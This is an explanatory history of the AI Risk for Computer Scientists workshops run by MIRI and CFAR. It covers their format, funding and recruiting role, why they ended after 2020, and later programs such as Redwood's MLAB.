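# Why the AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) workshops ended

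## What AIRCS was and how it stopped in March 2020

AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) was a series of free residential workshops that introduced programmers, mathematicians and other technically trained people to the risks of advanced AI. It ran from February 2018 to early 2020 in Bodega Bay, California. Some participants went on to work in AI alignment, the field of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. The COVID-19 pandemic interrupted the series in March 2020, and it never resumed. The organisers had planned more workshops for 2020 than they had held in either 2018 or 2019.

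Two nonprofits ran AIRCS together. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, did technical research on alignment. MIRI (2018) described itself as a mathematics and computer science nonprofit that wanted smarter-than-human AI to do humanity as much good as possible. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), founded in 2012, taught reasoning and decision-making. Its standard course, the "mainline" workshop, was open to people from any field. CFAR had tried combining the two subjects once before, without MIRI, in September 2016, when it ran most of a standard workshop and added a day about alignment.

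AIRCS grew out of MIRI's effort, starting at the end of 2017, to add about ten research staff within two years, mostly for a new, engineering-heavy line of research. MIRI aimed the first workshops, which were invite-only, at possible hires with a strong engineering background. By May 2019, CFAR was inviting any interested computer scientist to apply, with or without earlier experience of AI risk.

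### Four days in Bodega Bay

MIRI's web page for the series, *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*, described the workshops as four days long and free to attend. The organisers covered lodging, meals and travel from anywhere in the world. Participants flew to the Bay Area, met at MIRI's office and drove two hours to a former bed-and-breakfast that CFAR owned. Other descriptions put the length at four and a half or five days, which seems to be a difference in counting. Arthur Milchior, a logician who attended one workshop and wrote a long review of it, counted four days and five nights. MIRI's *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020) linked to his review and the discussion that followed with MIRI and CFAR staff.

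Each workshop had about 15 people according to the organisers, or about 20 according to Milchior. Sources also differ on how often the workshops ran. One organiser spoke of about nine a year, but according to an announcement for applicants there would be one every two months, or six a year. MIRI's annual counts are probably the most reliable. MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) reports eight workshops in 2018, and MIRI (2019) reports eight more in 2019. The estimate of nine may include extra sessions for alumni. Sixteen workshops of 15 people would mean about 240 places, filled by fewer than 240 people because many alumni returned for a second workshop after some months in their ordinary jobs.

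Despite the workshops' name, the organisers also took mathematicians, physicists and others with technical skill, and Milchior knew of an economist who was invited. They recruited heavily among functional programmers, who build software from functions much like those in mathematics, because MIRI thought their way of thinking suited the alignment problem and because it wrote much of its own code in Haskell, a functional language. Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer on MIRI's staff, attended eight to ten workshops, partly to learn which ways of talking about AI safety worked on hard-nosed computer scientists.

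CFAR (2019) described the curriculum as roughly half reasoning skills and half the alignment problem. The reasoning skills included "double crux", a technique in which two people who disagree look for the underlying belief that would change both their minds, and "circling", a group exercise in putting one's present feelings into words. Participants practised the reasoning techniques on a problem they chose, either about AI or from their personal lives. Classes ran for a little over an hour, with 20-minute breaks, and the staff repeated each class for several subgroups so that people could talk.

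Circling puzzled some attendees. One participant at Milchior's workshop asked why they were spending time on it when they had only four days and had come to talk about AI.

The other half covered forecasting, different researchers' views of where the technical difficulties lay, and possible paths for research, including approaches from outside MIRI. Much of it was argument. In one session Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI researcher who also handled recruiting, presented a rough calculation of when human-level AI might arrive. He estimated the computing done by a brain from the number of its neurons and how often they fire, then compared that with the speed and number of computer processors. The result was that a supercomputer of the day should already be able to simulate a person, and he asked the group what was wrong with the argument. Milchior answered that one would have to simulate the surroundings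 as well as the brain. His real objection, which he kept to himself, was that computing power is not enough unless somebody has worked out how to write the program.

The staff also worried about how the material might affect people. Anna Salamon of CFAR had participants list reasons why thinking about AI risk could be a bad idea, and one answer was panic. Milchior took away a rule that one should not explain AI risk to anyone who had not asked about it. Salamon later corrected this, saying it was her own habit, with exceptions, and that she had not meant it as a rule for others.

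### Who paid and who taught

Current and former staff of MIRI and CFAR ran the workshops. MIRI paid the direct expenses and lent some of its researchers as teachers. CFAR contributed about a third of its staff time from 2018 onwards. It also provided the house, which it had bought in 2018 with $800,000 for the down payment from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports work on existential risks.

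Only part of the cost of AIRCS is public. At the start of December 2019, CFAR expected about $215,000 in reimbursements from MIRI for both AIRCS and the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, a two-week course they also ran together, aimed more at mathematicians. MIRI spent just over $3.75 million in 2018, against a projection of $2.8 million. It said the largest use of the extra money was recruiting, with AIRCS as a leading example, but gave no separate figure for the workshops. When Open Philanthropy (2019), a large grantmaker, recommended $2,652,500 for MIRI over two years, it listed workshops for computer scientists among the planned activities.

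AIRCS had no income of its own. CFAR's mainline workshops brought in fees, but an AIRCS workshop could run only if someone was willing to pay for everyone who attended.

### A workshop that was also a job interview

MIRI gained staff from the money spent on AIRCS. In December 2019, it told donors that its hires and trial workers typically came out of the workshops, which it called the best way it knew to bring promising people into the work.

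Milchior applied to MIRI in 2019 after reading a post in which Shlegeris urged software engineers in the effective altruism movement to do so. He took an online programming quiz, then had two one-hour calls with a MIRI researcher. MIRI told him that it wanted to meet him at an AIRCS workshop before deciding on his application. It also gave him a well-paid two-day programming task.

In Bodega Bay, the two purposes conflicted. In the circling exercises, he was supposed to speak candidly about his feelings in front of people who might soon decide on his application. For the reasoning classes, he needed a personal problem to work on. His most pressing one was that he needed a salary, and his teacher might have a say in whether he got one. He had to fill in a feedback form on the workshop while still waiting for an answer. A MIRI staff member advised him to think of the event as a place to socialise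 and perhaps network. Half a week after it ended, Shlegeris told him that MIRI would not take his application further.

In a long reply to the review, Shlegeris disputed several of the remarks that Milchior attributed to staff, and Milchior acknowledged that his memory was imperfect. They largely agreed on the main point, and Shlegeris confirmed that the hiring decision had depended on the workshop. He had guessed beforehand that Milchior knew too little about AI safety to be a good fit right away, invited him as a gamble, and concluded at the workshop that the guess was right. He thought this was a reasonable way to hire, but he agreed that it was awkward and said he wished he knew how to do it better.

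Salamon replied that AIRCS was "not entirely a MIRI recruiting program, although it is partly that", and that she hoped participants would go into many different careers in AI safety. AIRCS graduates did also take positions at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, at the research nonprofit Ought and on OpenAI's alignment team. Her reply is less accurate about the workshops' purpose, since CFAR stated in its own progress report, published that same winter, that they were designed primarily to benefit MIRI's research programs.

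### What the organisers could show for it

That report, from December 2019, contains the fullest count of results. By then, MIRI had hired six AIRCS graduates. Twelve graduates, presumably including those six, had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research. Three of the twelve had since left, two from internships and one from a full-time job, and were not working as alignment researchers. CFAR believed AIRCS had played a "non-trivial causal role" in nine of the twelve cases.

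Twelve people out of at most 240 or so is about one in twenty, and twelve was a substantial number for such a small field. CFAR counted only 66 technical alignment researchers in total at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the alignment teams of DeepMind and OpenAI. MIRI expected its whole research team to number 20 by February 2020. Still, the results fell somewhat short of early hopes. In its review of 2018, published in May 2019, MIRI thought that around ten of that year's participants had good prospects of joining within a year, in addition to one who already had. Seven months later, a total of six people from both years of workshops had joined.

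The figure of nine is less certain than the others. CFAR left the details of its method to a separate document on its impact data, but an earlier count suggests that its estimates rested largely on what alumni reported and the staff's own judgement. CFAR's *August Newsletter*, from 2019, listed eight alumni in new full-time safety jobs, roughly half of whom had said that AIRCS played a substantial role in the move. Between August and December, the share of cases that CFAR credited to AIRCS rose from about half to three quarters. The workshops had not necessarily become more effective, since the December count also included internships and required only a "non-trivial" role rather than a "substantial" one.

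Measuring a workshop's effect requires knowing what participants would have done without it, and CFAR thought that neither its staff nor the participants were much good at predicting that. Milchior, for example, was already a candidate when MIRI sent him to Bodega Bay. If MIRI had hired him, the statistics would have included him among the AIRCS graduates MIRI hired, although he had approached MIRI before attending a workshop. CFAR did not report how many of the six had arrived by the same route. The statistics could also understate the workshops' effect, because in CFAR's experience programs of this kind often took a couple of years to show results, and in December 2019 the oldest AIRCS cohort had attended less than two years earlier.

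### The stop

Neither organisation planned to wind down the workshops. CFAR expected its 2020 strategy to look much the same from outside as in the previous two years, with a similar mix of workshops and continued recruiting for MIRI. But it was also looking for new funders. MIRI wanted to go from eight AIRCS workshops to ten, to try new versions of the format, and to hire around ten more researchers by the end of 2021.

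One AIRCS workshop took place in 2020. In a letter to its followers at the end of that year, CFAR said the year had started well, with a mainline workshop and an AIRCS workshop. CFAR did not date the AIRCS workshop, but the order of events places it in January or February. At the beginning of March, CFAR cancelled every in-person workshop for the rest of the year, mainly so that people would have time to prepare for the virus. One of the cancelled workshops was due to start within a week, and was evidently the mainline workshop scheduled for 4 to 8 March.

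The decision covered all of CFAR's in-person teaching, and CFAR did not single out AIRCS when explaining it. The staff then took a break from workshops until about September. When they went back to developing and teaching their material, the projects they described were a coaching experiment, a new course on careful observation and an online workshop for a software company's staff. They mentioned no plan to revive AIRCS.

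Neither CFAR nor MIRI announced that the workshops had ended. For a time the organisers evidently saw the interruption as a pause, since applicants who used MIRI's online form, *Apply*, could expect to hear back "after the COVID situation dies down". MIRI later wrote at the top of its AIRCS page that, as of 2023, it was not actively planning any AIRCS workshops but might run more in the future.

The workshop calendar on the same page lists MIRI's most recent workshops in late 2019 and early 2020, before the pandemic, so the series is no longer active. Readers could easily think otherwise, because MIRI left the old description, written in the present tense, below the notice.

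## MIRI's research setback and the end of its recruiting drive

MIRI's AIRCS page gave no reason why no more workshops were planned, and mentioned the pandemic only to say when the last ones were held. COVID explains why the workshops stopped in March 2020, but not why they hadn't resumed by 2023. In the meantime, MIRI had largely given up on the research it had been hiring for.

### Research that needed engineers

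Developers build most modern AI systems by gradient descent. They measure how far a neural network's output is from what they want, adjust its internal numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this many times. The resulting systems can be very capable, but nobody designed their inner workings, which are hard to understand. In 2017 MIRI began looking for a different foundation for AI that people could understand well enough to align.

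Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, explained the thinking in *2018 Update* (2018). He worried that a system trained towards one goal could end up pursuing another. His example was evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who like ice cream and use birth control. MIRI wanted optimisation methods (ways of searching for better solutions) that were transparent from the start, even if they were slower or harder to use than machine learning. Soares called this "blue sky" research and guessed that most outsiders would see no practical use in it.

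He described the purpose as "deconfusion", or being able to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". MIRI had pursued this since 2014 through Agent Foundations, its mathematical research on how a system can reason about a world it is part of. That work needed a rare kind of mathematician. In the new research, staff would write software to test their intuitions, and Soares thought excellent engineers from many backgrounds could speed it up. Applicants needed the ability of a high-end Google programmer, but did not need a doctorate, machine learning training or research experience. AIRCS drew on the same pool, and in 2018 it was open only to people who Buck Shlegeris thought were probably above MIRI's technical hiring bar.

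Most of the research was also "nondisclosed by default", meaning that results stayed inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them. Soares argued that half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders, that writing them up took time away from research, and that a better understanding of alignment might also help other people build more powerful AI. Researchers had also reported that they could think more freely at closed retreats. Soares expected substantial drawbacks too. He listed first that MIRI would find it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers, and he promised to work hard to offset this. One of the routes he then recommended to interested readers was AIRCS, where they could spend a few days with MIRI researchers whose work they could not read.

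Soares was emphatic that MIRI was not doing field-building but aiming "simply and only" at research progress. He described the scope of AIRCS as wider than hiring for MIRI, and the workshops also benefited other organisations. But an organisation aiming only at research progress would have less reason to pay for them once it no longer needed the recruits.

### Hiring, 2017 to 2019

MIRI (2017) set a target of about ten new research staff in two years and said most would be software engineers. It had already made its first engineering hires, before any AIRCS workshop took place. They included Jesse Liptrap, who had spent four years at Google, and Nick Tarleton, a former lead architect at a search startup.

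Towards the end of 2018, MIRI had added only two research staff. By December 2019 it had added eight, and a ninth was due to start in February 2020 (MIRI, 2019), so it had very nearly met its target. MIRI spent roughly $1.9 million in 2017 and projected $3.5 million for 2019, but it spent around $6 million that year. Salaries made up most of its expenses, and it expected to keep hiring at a similar rate.

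### From "steady progress" to "largely failed"

Soares was already somewhat disappointed by then. He told donors in December 2019 that the year's progress had been slower than expected, though he had "a sense of steady progress". For example, he had noticed that order theory, a branch of mathematics about how things can be ranked, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. But he had expected more exciting results sooner, and had spent too much time clearing up his own confusion. He still thought such results would come reasonably soon, and MIRI remained optimistic that more staff would mean faster progress.

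Twelve months later he had changed his mind. In a strategy update that MIRI published in December 2020, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Part of the reason was its slow progress. Soares believed alignment research had to be finished before the arrival of AI with human-like general abilities, and he thought it better to abandon a project that would miss that deadline and try something else.

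He was unsure why the research had failed. MIRI might have carried it out badly, the subject might be too difficult, or the underlying theory might be flawed. The reason matters for recruiting, because a project that failed through poor execution could be worth trying again, perhaps with new engineers. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory, and some staff stayed to try to rescue the work. Others turned to different experiments, and an undisclosed number were leaving as MIRI moved away from the lines of research that had suited them.

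At the start of 2021, MIRI was considering whether to support a wider range of research approaches, commit to an entirely new one, or carry parts of the old theory forward in another form. Any of these could eventually have required more engineers, but until MIRI chose one, it had no particular job to recruit for. It was unlikely to adopt another group's program, because its research leadership remained pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals it had seen. MIRI was also thinking of leaving Berkeley, so it could not be sure where new hires would work.

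MIRI wrote in its newsletter that it was "scaling back" the 2017 research directions, and it continued to support them on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022. But the shrinking program did not need the ten extra people MIRI had planned to hire, or workshops to recruit them.

The pandemic may have hastened the decision. Many of MIRI's researchers spent 2020 living and working in quarantine groups in fairly rural places. MIRI thought this had led to shorter feedback cycles and more changes of direction, the biggest of which was the move away from the 2017 research. COVID and the research failure therefore partly overlap as explanations for the end of the workshops, although Soares's disappointment began before the pandemic.

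MIRI also ended that year with a high opinion of small gatherings. It wrote that small retreats on effective altruism or alignment seemed to produce an unusual number of productive conversations, and it hoped to make its everyday workplace more like them. This praise doesn't directly apply to AIRCS, which was a recruiting workshop rather than a research retreat, but it makes it unlikely that MIRI had turned against putting people in a house together for several days to talk about alignment.

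### Whether MIRI could still afford the workshops

A lack of money would be a simpler explanation, and MIRI did spend more than it raised in 2020. It listed $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy and $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both grantmakers, and about $1.1 million from other contributors. The total was roughly $6.4 million, while MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million. It had originally expected to spend $6.8 million, and attributed most of the overrun to moving staff and taking precautions against COVID-19.

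However, MIRI did not behave like an organisation short of funds. It budgeted between $6 million and $7.5 million for 2021, with the upper end about equal to its 2020 spending. It also decided against a formal winter fundraiser because it had already received strong support and preferred to approach donors once its plans were more solid.

MIRI had already secured much of its money for 2021. In April 2020, it announced its largest grant to date, $7.7 million over two years from Open Philanthropy (MIRI, 2020). Together with the remainder of an earlier grant, this covered about 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021.

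Two more large gifts followed in the spring of 2021, when vaccines were becoming widely available in the United States. MIRI reported in *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) that an anonymous cryptocurrency investor had given about $15.6 million, of which it could spend up to $2.5 million a year until 2024 and the rest from 2025. Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave another $4.4 million. Including the Open Philanthropy money, MIRI had over $11 million available for a year in which it expected to spend at most $7.5 million.

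AIRCS would have been a small part of such a budget. CFAR expected MIRI to reimburse $215,000, which was not the full cost of the workshops, but MIRI could have afforded even several times that amount. There is also no sign that a funder objected. Open Philanthropy knew of the workshops when it recommended its 2019 grant, which was for general support.

MIRI's later spending also counts against a financial explanation, because it fell when MIRI could have afforded to spend more. According to MIRI (2025), its yearly spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020, when the team was at its largest, and fell to $5.4 million in 2022. MIRI (2024) said it had not needed to raise money for some time because of the gifts of 2020 and 2021 and because it had scaled back its ambitions in alignment research.

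### Anna Salamon's explanation

The most direct account of why AIRCS did not come back is a comment Anna Salamon wrote in October 2021, in an online discussion of the relationship between CFAR and MIRI and whether one served as a funnel into the other. Salamon predicted that CFAR would not be the same sort of funnel in future. She wrote that MIRI had sponsored AIRCS to recruit for specific research programs, which had since been discontinued, and so AIRCS "won't be so much of a thing anymore". She gave this as the main reason there had been no AIRCS after vaccines became available, "not just COVID".

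By her account, AIRCS had lost its sponsor, but she was interested in running similar programs and guessed that some others at CFAR were too, especially if outside groups would help with the expenses or provide researchers. These programs would be less specific to MIRI, because they would no longer be meant to recruit for it.

This account comes from a single forum comment by Salamon, who was in a very good position to know. In 2018 she was CFAR's president and a member of MIRI's board, and Soares mentioned that she was helping to run some of MIRI's recruiting events. She was writing less than a year after MIRI's change of course. But she was speaking for herself rather than for either organisation, and she was answering people who were uneasy about CFAR's role as a recruiting channel. Being able to tell them that the recruiting was over was convenient, which might have affected her emphasis,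 though it is hard to see why she would have invented the sequence of events.

MIRI does not appear to have published its own reason for ending the workshops, but its statements about its research and hiring fit Salamon's account well. MIRI dated the start of the cutbacks in its alignment research to late 2020 and 2021, which matches the timing in her explanation. Later, when MIRI staff considered the pandemic over for practical purposes, they said the organisation was doing only a little hiring. It was short of people who could generate promising new alignment ideas, and of executives who could run large projects with little supervision. They suggested that other applicants try Redwood Research, a newer alignment organisation with a much greater need for engineers. This strongly supports Salamon's view, because the pandemic was no longer an obstacle and MIRI still was not looking for the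 kind of person AIRCS had been set up to find.

Her word "discontinued" is a little too strong, since MIRI kept some of the 2017 research going. This matters little for AIRCS, because the small part that remained would not have needed a recruiting drive. Her explanation also covers only the period after vaccines became available. MIRI announced the failure nine months after CFAR had cancelled its workshops.

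### What MIRI recruited for later

MIRI took on a few alignment researchers after AIRCS, but it found some of them elsewhere. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, Kwa (2023) described a team that began with three people in September 2022, loosely mentored by Soares. Around January 2023 it added two more from MATS, a training program for new alignment researchers. Kwa was disappointed with the output and regretted, among other things, that nobody on the team had more research experience. He thought anyone in a similar position should have a few years of it. MIRI's engineering jobs in 2018 had required no research experience. A teammate who joined later objected somewhat to the negative tone of Kwa's account.

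In 2024 MIRI made public communication and policy its top priority. *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart 2024) explained that MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about international agreements to halt the development of the most advanced AI. MIRI was growing again, but it was now recruiting communications staff, along with researchers and writers for a new team on technical governance, which studies the technical side of regulation. That team had two members, including Peter Barnett, who had been on Kwa's alignment team, and it hoped to reach five to eight by the end of the year.

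At the end of June 2024, the Agent Foundations team, which did MIRI's older mathematical research, left to continue as independent researchers (MIRI 2024). Soares and Yudkowsky had come to doubt that such work would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leadership had considered redirecting the team or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided it was best to part ways.

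The MIRI Summer Fellows Program had been the usual entry point for people interested in Agent Foundations. MIRI (2019) advertised the fifth edition for August 2019, and later that year MIRI was considering a shorter version for 2020. There is no sign that the shorter version or any later edition took place, and MIRI does not seem to have announced an end to the program. As with AIRCS, the pandemic would explain the lack of a program in summer 2020 but not in later years.

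MIRI was more explicit about MIRIx, a program that reimbursed volunteers for holding local workshops on AI safety. These ranged from an evening with friends and some MIRI papers to several days of research, and there were groups in places as far apart as Canberra, Prague and Vancouver. MIRI said it funded them to get more people thinking about the subject and to find researchers to invite to its main workshops or hire. It discontinued the program as of 2024.

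By the end of 2025, MIRI had about seven full-time communications staff and a governance team, and supported only "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research". For 2026 it was looking for, among others, someone to track developments in AI, someone to measure which arguments were persuading people, and researchers with policy experience. The governance team planned an eight-week fellowship for early 2026, according to *Announcing* (yams, Barnett and colleagues, 2025).

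MIRI's first fundraiser in six years brought in $3.4 million, well short of its $6 million target, but Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, later gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) said that together these donations roughly tripled its reserves and that it could now be much more confident about new hires. In the autumn of 2026, MIRI was publicising work that included a policy memo on China's statements about AI governance, a news and analysis channel called AI StopWatch, and a research workshop on technical governance in Seoul.

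## How CFAR scaled down and changed its purpose

CFAR could in principle have run programs like AIRCS with other partners, and in October 2021 Salamon still hoped it would. But CFAR had been shrinking since before the pandemic, and by then it had not held one of its own mainline workshops for well over a year.

### Strains before the pandemic

In December 2019, CFAR reported that its staff was considerably smaller than in 2017 and 2018, though still large enough to run plenty of workshops. It had enough money for about 12 months, counting grant payments still to come, and did not consider the situation urgent. But it was unsure of its long-term funding from institutions, which made planning difficult and forced staff to spend more time raising money.

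Staff also burned out regularly. Of the 13 long-term employees who had left CFAR, five said burnout was a substantial part of the reason. Staff typically spent a third of their workdays at workshops, where they worked nearly all their waking hours and sometimes stayed up late to fix a sudden problem. One former employee, who had taken over from a burnt-out colleague and then left "fairly burnt", doubted that a shortage of operations staff was a major cause.

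AIRCS had taken the place of other programs, and CFAR had held its total number of workshop days roughly constant for three years. But fewer people were now doing the same amount of teaching, so each presumably had more to do. For 2020, CFAR was considering three-month sprints, each followed by a month's sabbatical, so that staff could learn, rest and work on their own projects.

### From a sabbatical to four part-timers

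CFAR cancelled its workshops in March 2020 and began what it called a "workshop sabbatical", which gave staff their break sooner than they expected. A staff member answering the online question *How is it going with CFAR?* wrote that CFAR had planned to set aside a couple of months for a sabbatical anyway. It had not decided what to do next, and was considering online workshops, mentoring by video call and helping other organisations. The sabbatical lasted about six months.

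The cancellation also ended CFAR's instructor training. CFAR had intended the March mainline workshop as a sort of final exam for the trainees. Without it, CFAR closed the program, though many trainees went on to help with other projects. This left CFAR, already short of staff, without a program to train more.

CFAR operated on a small scale in late 2020. Alumni could pay a coach $40 an hour, with the first session free, for help with problems such as stalled research or feeling overwhelmed. CFAR had reported a year earlier that it had enough money for 12 months, but it held no fundraiser that winter, so it was probably not in immediate financial trouble.

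CFAR continued to shrink nonetheless. In 2022 Salamon wrote in an online discussion that it was "not defunct". She said it had a core staff of four, including herself, all working part-time for hourly pay, and a looser group of trained instructors who usually did only a few hours of CFAR work a year.

A "telos committee", from the Greek word for purpose, decided how to spend CFAR's money. It checked that the person proposing a project had a real personal desire to do it, and otherwise tried not to interfere. CFAR stopped doing anything that nobody personally wanted to do, including the mainline workshops. One reader objected that much valuable work is boring, and that such a rule would select against it. For a program like AIRCS, a sponsor with money and vacancies would no longer have been enough, because someone at CFAR also had to want to run it.

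Salamon thought mainlines had done many people good, but at that point she didn't "quite have the stomach" to run them herself. In *Comment reply*, a longer post from the same year, she wrote that CFAR had made less progress than one might have hoped towards an art of rationality that helps with problems like AI risk. Her best guess was that it had met the same sort of barriers as other self-help movements.

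Another reason she gave was that MIRI was now mostly not recruiting. She wrote that her work at CFAR had in practice been aimed at helping MIRI recruit, with only some effort going into rationality for its own sake. Helping MIRI recruit was therefore "no longer a viable model for impact", and she was trying to understand the world instead of running mainline workshops at scale. This suggests that when MIRI's hiring drive ended, CFAR lost both AIRCS and much of its president's motive for running the mainline workshops, which had never been specific to MIRI.

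### Donors who paid for recruiting

CFAR's income had depended on the same recruiting. In CFAR's December 2025 fundraising post, Salamon, by then its executive director, wrote that a large majority of its donations between 2012 and 2020 had come from donors concerned about AI risk. They gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI and, to a lesser extent, other AI safety groups, or because they believed it would help with AI risk in some other way. She did not say how much each kind of donor gave.

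Workshop fees depended on similar hopes. Many participants came from the effective altruism movement and had heard that a CFAR workshop would make them better at doing good. Salamon thought they were less reluctant to pay $3,900 because they saw it as an expense for the cause.

CFAR's 2019 account to donors is consistent with this. Of the 66 alignment researchers it counted, 38 had attended a workshop of some kind, and CFAR believed that workshops had helped bring about at least 15 of their careers. It acknowledged that MIRI's research had benefited disproportionately, and told readers who thought little of that research to lower their estimate of CFAR's impact. A year later, MIRI's leaders had lost most of their hope in the main part of that research.

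The timing doesn't fit well with the explanation that CFAR shrank because donors left and money ran short. In autumn 2022 CFAR could still run four workshops free of charge, which it later attributed to a different funding environment. Its finances looked much worse at the end of 2025, when it had about $129,000, or roughly four months' expenses, but by then it had been a small part-time organisation for more than three years.

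### Salamon's change of mind

Salamon also came to doubt the recruiting itself. She says her doubts began in 2020, and she has found them hard to put into words. When CFAR announced its new workshops in September 2025, she wrote that she had become worried about strategies for getting large numbers of people to "sync up" their information, citing the US Democrats as an example. She thought such strategies were predictably useless in certain ways, and that her work at CFAR and her recruiting for MIRI had involved too much of this. She added that fear and urgency about AI had made this worse.

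Her December post stated the idea as a principle for running an organisation. The people who give it money, effort or trust should have their own reasons to think it helps with something they care about, and should be able to see whether it does. The old CFAR often failed this test. Staff worked 60 hours a week or more, and guests tried out new mental habits, partly for a distant effect on AI that they had no way to check.

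She gave three reasons for the principle. People usually learn more from their own mistakes than from someone else's, just as a chess player learns little by making moves a friend recommends. Guests who get used to deferring to instructors about what to do with their own minds may later defer to a cult leader. And an organisation that does not need to benefit the people it runs on may spread ideas and habits that are bad for them.

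She also criticized how she had viewed participants. She had been frightened about AI all the time, and had been most interested in those who might do good safety work, give money or spread CFAR's culture. She wrote that she could no longer run the old workshops herself, although she could probably cheer for someone else who did.

This change of mind came in the same year as the pandemic and the failure of MIRI's research, so its effect is hard to isolate. It probably did not end AIRCS, since Salamon still wanted to run something similar in October 2021. Her doubts better explain why CFAR never built a successor with another partner. But she gave her fullest account of them about five years later, so they may have been less settled in 2020 than they now appear.

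### Objections to starting again

Some people who knew CFAR well did not want it to resume workshops, most prominently Duncan Sabien, who worked there from 2015 to 2019, was its curriculum director for much of that time and wrote its handbook. Replying to CFAR's announcement in September 2025, he wrote that he would strongly discourage friends and family from attending. He said he had seen that certain staff did not reliably put participants' interests first and had their own agendas, which they often did not disclose. He thought this had caused no problem for more than 95% of participants, but he expected it to continue because some of the same people were still involved.

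Salamon disagreed. She said she had always felt a duty of care, and that when she had an agenda such as recruiting for AI safety, she had generally told the participant about it. She wanted instead to correct a mistake about how CFAR affected the thinking of groups. She conceded that past workshops had probably done subtle damage to some people's skills and outlook, in ways that were hard to track, and that this could happen again. She still thought that, on balance, CFAR should reopen, because many former participants had told her, sometimes years later, that they were glad they had come.

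Another former staff member defended AIRCS in particular. This person wrote that the workshops were openly a way of recruiting for MIRI and that about a quarter of the content was circling. Staff could spend days in deep personal conversation with someone and then decide fairly quickly, in a meeting, not to select that person. The staff had discussed this tension at the time, and the writer knew of no case of staff treating an AIRCS participant badly.

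Sabien said he could not be more specific, so an outsider cannot judge whether he is right about particular staff. But Salamon's description of the old workshops supports part of his complaint, since she agrees that participants' usefulness for AI safety influenced how much attention she gave them. A new AIRCS would bring that problem back, because sorting participants by usefulness was part of its purpose.

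### The mainline workshops return

CFAR's accounts of its quiet years are not quite consistent. CFAR (2025) describes itself as active from 2012 to 2020 and then "pretty quiet until mid-2025", and on its home page it writes that it ran about 60 workshops up to early 2020 and then "declared narrative bankruptcy". But CFAR also describes its November 2025 mainline workshop as its first since 2022, which implies that it ran one that year.

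The workshops in between were the four free ones, held in a village about 90 minutes from Prague. CFAR advertised them as updated mainlines, the first in nearly three years. They were planned for dates between 29 September and 21 November 2022, with the last still to be confirmed. CFAR later said it ran all four, so the last of the earlier mainlines was probably in November 2022. CFAR may leave them out of its history because they were something of a side project. One of the two leaders wrote "I'm not CFAR" and described a group of CFAR developers working with a couple of the core staff.

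The more lasting revival began with a three-day trial in Berkeley in June 2025, which CFAR called the first live test of some of its new material. Full mainline workshops followed in California in November 2025 and near Austin, Texas, in January 2026. CFAR planned them for about 25 guests over four and a half days, as before. Roughly two thirds of the classes were old, and the rest covered subjects such as pride in craftsmanship and where people find the energy for difficult work.

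CFAR had hoped to hold about four mainlines in 2026. By June it had held only the one in Austin. It then announced another in the San Francisco Bay Area from 30 September to 4 October, but it does not seem to have published anything about whether that workshop took place or how it went.

The new workshops have been losing money. Guests pay between $2,000 and $5,000 depending on income, and some receive financial aid. CFAR lost about $28,400 on the November workshop and expected to lose roughly $130,600 on the four planned for 2026. It could hardly have paid for a free program like AIRCS, since the reimbursements it was expecting from MIRI in December 2019 exceeded all the money it had at the end of 2025.

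CFAR still has the house in Bodega Bay where AIRCS took place. The house has been a significant net expense since 2020, because CFAR ran fewer programs there and had few outside bookings. CFAR has since brought in caretakers and is trying to rent the house out more, for example to Inkhaven, whose residents spent a weekend there. For 2026 it expected about $285,000 in costs and $200,000 in rent from other groups. In an emergency, CFAR could sell the house and live on the proceeds for a few years. Anyone who wanted to run AIRCS again would therefore have a venue.

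The new CFAR has a different purpose, however. It compares its workshops to a convention for rationality hobbyists, and it lists no classes on AI alignment. Salamon wrote in December 2025 that CFAR does not work backwards from a goal such as "help recruit people to AI safety work". She no longer asks donors to give for that reason either. If the new approach cannot support itself, she plans to close CFAR rather than return to the old one.

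## Which later programs do what AIRCS did

No organisation has called any program the successor to AIRCS, and MIRI names none on its page about the workshops. In October 2021, Salamon offered to run something similar with outside partners. The offer seems not to have led to anything, though graduates of CFAR's instructor training could also have used CFAR's venue and money for such a project. CFAR's own later workshops taught general reasoning.

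Other organisations now do much of what AIRCS did. AIRCS introduced technically strong newcomers to the arguments about AI risk, taught them reasoning skills, brought them together in a house for a few days and found staff for MIRI. Several later programs do one or two of these things, usually without a visible connection to AIRCS.

### Bootcamps in machine learning

The clearest connection between AIRCS and a later program is Buck Shlegeris, who recruited for MIRI at AIRCS and later worked at the alignment organisation Redwood Research. There he and Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of the coding school App Academy, designed the curriculum of the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB). Redwood first ran MLAB with the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure in Berkeley in January 2022, for three weeks with an optional fourth.

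Participants in the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) paid nothing, as at AIRCS. In *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*, Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure offered free travel, housing and food, and expected about 20 "technically talented effective altruists". 28 people took part, working at Constellation, a shared office that MIRI staff also used.

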